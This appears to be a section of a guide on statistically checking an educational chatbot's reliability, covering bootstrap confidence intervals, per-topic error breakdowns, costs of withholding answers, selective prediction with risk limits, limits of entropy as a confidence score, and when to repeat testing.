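Each number also needs a confidence interval. A bootstrap estimates one by drawing new samples from the labelled data, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the measure each time. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues did this 1,000 times in their grading study. They sampled by student, keeping all of each student's answers together, because those answers tend to resemble each other. Most of their 95% intervals for ECE were between 0.014 and 0.057 wide, with thousands of labelled responses in each data set.

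Questions can cause the same problem. If 20 students ask about one worksheet item and the chatbot makes the same mistake each time, that is one mistake, not 20 independent ones. The chemistry set in the grading study had 8,392 responses but only four questions, so resampling students gives little idea of how ECE would change with new questions. A cautious developer could run the bootstrap once by student and once by question, then report the wider interval.

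### A case with 600 answers

Suppose a developer has chosen a threshold in advance and tests it on 600 labelled answers (the figures are invented). Of these, 300 score above the threshold, and 285 of those are right. The developer then breaks the 300 down by topic and finds that 40 are about electrolysis.

| Answers above the threshold | Number | Right | Share right | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
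| Electrolysis | 40 | 32 | 80% | 65% to 90% |
| All other topics | 260 | 253 | 97% | 95% to 99% |
| Total | 300 | 285 | 95% | 92% to 97% |

The total is accurate for the whole school, but a student revising electrolysis gets a wrong answer one time in five. Electrolysis makes up 13% of the answers shown but accounts for eight of the 15 errors. If errors were equally likely in every topic, about two would be in electrolysis, and eight or more would happen less than once in a thousand tests.

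The interval for the total describes how much overall accuracy might vary if the developer drew another sample with the same mix of topics. It doesn't account for a student's own mix, which may be very different. Before the chemistry exam, far more than 13% of a student's questions might be about electrolysis.

Small groups give imprecise estimates. If the developer had only ten electrolysis answers and eight were right, the interval would run from about 49% to 94%, which is too wide to show a problem. With dozens of topics, a few will look bad by chance, so the developer can treat a bad result as a reason to label more answers on that topic. The same breakdown is useful for grade level, difficulty and particularly language, since reward models can score translations of the same answer quite differently. The gap between topics in this example is realistic, since Agnihotri and Kapoor found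 one about as large between general knowledge and graduate-level science.

### What coverage costs

The threshold leaves 300 of the 600 questions without an answer. Suppose 195 of those withheld answers were right and 105 were wrong. The table compares three policies.

| Policy | Coverage | Wrong answers shown | Errors among shown answers | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show everything | 100% | 120 | 20% | 0 |
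| Use the threshold | 50% | 15 | 5% | 195 |
| Use the threshold and withhold electrolysis | 43% | 7 | 2.7% | 227 |

The threshold prevents 105 errors by withholding 300 answers, or about three withheld answers per error, so it is worth using if a wrong answer is at least three times as harmful as a withheld one. Withholding answers about electrolysis as well means eight fewer errors and 40 more withheld answers, so it is worth doing only if a wrong answer is at least five times as harmful.

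Some of this cost is unavoidable. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives the smallest share of answers that a system must withhold to bring its error rate down from μ to a target α:

(μ − α) / (1 − α).

For a chatbot that is wrong 20% of the time and a target error rate of 5%, the minimum share of answers to withhold is 0.15 / 0.95, or about 16%. With a perfect score, the system would reach the target by withholding 95 of the 600 answers, all of them wrong. In the example, it withholds 300, which is 205 more, because its score doesn't separate right from wrong answers perfectly.

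The same costs can set the threshold directly. If a wrong answer costs c and a withheld one costs w, showing an answer with probability p of being right is better when

(1 − p) × c < w, or p > 1 − w/c.

If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as a withheld one, the system should show only answers with a probability of being correct above 0.9. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers often trace this kind of rule to a 1970 paper by Chow. The rule needs calibrated probabilities, and it applies to each answer rather than to the average of the answers shown. Suppose the system shows 300 answers and 95% of them are right, but 60 of the 300 have estimated probabilities just above 0.9 and only 51 of those 60 are right. The system should withhold those 60 because their accuracy is 85%, which is below the threshold.

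The harm from withholding an answer or giving a wrong one depends on the circumstances, so no study can supply a figure for it. Withholding does little harm if a teacher replies within minutes, but a student working at home the night before an exam may get no help at all. A wrong answer does more harm in a topic that later lessons build on. Teachers can judge these harms better than developers can.

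### Selective answering with a risk limit

A system that answers only when its score passes a threshold is doing selective answering, also called selective prediction. Instead of estimating costs, a school may want a promise such as "at most 5% of the answers shown are wrong". Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a method that works with any score, calibrated or not:

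1. Choose a list of possible thresholds before looking at the labels.
2. For each threshold, count the labelled answers that pass and how many of them are wrong.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate, for instance with the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses the exact binomial distribution.
4. Use the threshold that lets the most answers through while keeping the bound below the limit.

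In the 600-answer case, 15 of the 300 answers shown were wrong, which gives an observed error rate of 5% and a 95% upper bound of about 7.6%. The developer could promise a limit of 8% or 10% but not 5%, which would have required eight errors or fewer. If the developer had used the same labels to pick the threshold from a list of ten, the bound would rise to about 9.2%, because the best of ten results partly reflects luck. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the risk of a threshold chosen on the labelled data as a separate statistical question.

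Withholding answers about electrolysis would leave seven errors in 260 answers, which gives an upper bound on the error rate of just under 5%. But the developer chose that topic because of its errors in this sample, so the bound isn't valid until a new sample confirms it. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) addresses the more general problem of controlling risk within groups.

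Dong and Shinnou tested their method on TriviaQA with seven language models. They used semantic entropy as the score, which measures how much several answers to the same question differ in meaning. They repeated the test 100 times with different splits of the data. The table shows the average share of questions that four of the models answered under two limits.

| Model | Error rate when answering everything | Answered with a 5% limit | Answered with a 10% limit |
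|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 72% | 94% |
| Vicuna 13B | 11.6% | 57% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.3% | 24% (no threshold found in 34 splits) | 52% |
| Vicuna 7B | 16.9% | 30% (no threshold found in 99 splits) | 57% |

Halving the limit reduced the number of questions Llama could answer by about a fifth and the number Qwen could answer by more than half. Llama and Vicuna 13B were wrong about equally often, but Llama could answer many more questions at a 5% limit, presumably because its entropy better separated right answers from wrong ones. When no threshold passes, the method reports that the limit is unattainable, which is useful for a school to know before students start using the system.

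The experiments were less strict than the theory. Dong and Shinnou tried every observed score as a threshold without correcting for the number of tries, and they counted an answer as right if its wording was similar enough to the reference. Vicuna 7B got a threshold for the 5% limit in only one split, where its error rate on the test questions was 5.7%.

A risk limit is also only as reliable as the labels used to set the threshold. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, tested two systems that turn questions into database queries. They set thresholds to limit risk to 10%, using automatic labels that counted a query as right if it returned the expected result on one database. When two experts judged the answers without seeing those labels, the risk was 20.0% for one system and 17.2% for the other. A stricter automatic check also disagreed with the experts, rejecting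 many answers they accepted and accepting some they rejected.

Liu and colleagues count wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines to answer. In the 600-answer case, that would be 15 out of 600, or 2.5%, instead of 5% of the answers shown. A school comparing two products should check which definition each developer uses.

### Why entropy alone is not enough

Entropy is a popular score because it needs no labelled answers. It is low when a chatbot gives the same answer every time, which often suggests that the answer is correct, but a chatbot can also repeat the same mistake. If it wrongly answers "entanglement" all ten times to a question about Schrödinger's cat, the entropy is zero and the answer passes any threshold.

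Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found many such cases in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on TriviaQA and two sets of biomedical and medical questions. Many of Qwen3 4B's answers on TriviaQA, both right and wrong, had an entropy near zero, so no entropy threshold can separate the right ones from the wrong ones.

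Besides entropy, the study used a small classifier trained on labelled answers to predict from the model's internal state whether it would answer correctly. On TriviaQA, entropy had the higher AUROC for Llama 3.2 3B (0.884 against 0.813), while the classifier did better for Qwen (0.888 against 0.844). The two signals were only moderately correlated, and combining them generally beat entropy alone.

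The difference mattered at strict error limits. For Ministral 8B on the biomedical questions, thresholds based on entropy let through clearly more errors than the target allowed, while the combined score stayed much closer to it. The main exception was semantic entropy on the medical questions, the hardest set, where adding the classifier didn't reliably help. All the answers were short, so the result may not hold for long explanations.

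A reward score might work as a second signal, since it can be low even when the chatbot gives the same answer every time. But a reward model may give a high score to an answer that reflects the chatbot's misconception, and Phillips and colleagues didn't test a reward model. A developer could check whether fitting a logistic curve to both entropy and reward score improves the Brier score on the test part.

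Developers can also train a chatbot to state its confidence in a way that is more useful for selection. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that rewarding each confidence only for being near 1 on right answers and near 0 on wrong ones pushes too many confidences to the extremes, so a threshold can't separate very safe answers from fairly safe ones. Their method instead compares each answer's confidence with thresholds calculated from a whole set of answers. On mathematics questions, coverage at a 5% error rate rose from 0.8% with the earlier reward, RLCR, to 42.4%, with the same accuracy. When they trained on questions about Wikipedia articles and tested on other subjects, coverage rose from 12.3% to 23.6%.

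These coverage figures are for the threshold that works best on the test labels, so a threshold fixed in advance would probably do somewhat worse. Strict error limits also reduce coverage in grading. In the best runs that Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues report, only about 11% to 20% of grading decisions could be accepted at a 5% error rate.

### When to repeat the test

The risk limit guaranteed by Dong and Shinnou holds only while the chatbot, its sampling settings and the mix of questions stay the same as in the test. A new model or prompt changes the answers, and a new syllabus brings new topics and sometimes changes which answers count as right. England's Department for Education, in *Generative AI product safety expectations*, asks developers to test new versions or models sufficiently before release. That guidance is about safety in general, and calibration is a sensible addition.

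A new model will write different answers to the same questions, so teachers can reuse the questions but will usually need to label the new answers. They can save time by writing a short reference answer for each question during the first test.

Between full tests, a small check can catch large increases in the error rate. Suppose 5% of the answers shown were wrong in the original test. Each month, teachers label 100 randomly chosen answers that students saw, and the developer repeats the full test if ten or more are wrong. If the error rate is still 5%, the check triggers a repeat only about 3% of the time. It catches a rise to 15% about 94% of the time, but a rise to 10% only about 55%. To notice smaller changes sooner, a school has to label more answers or combine the results of several months.
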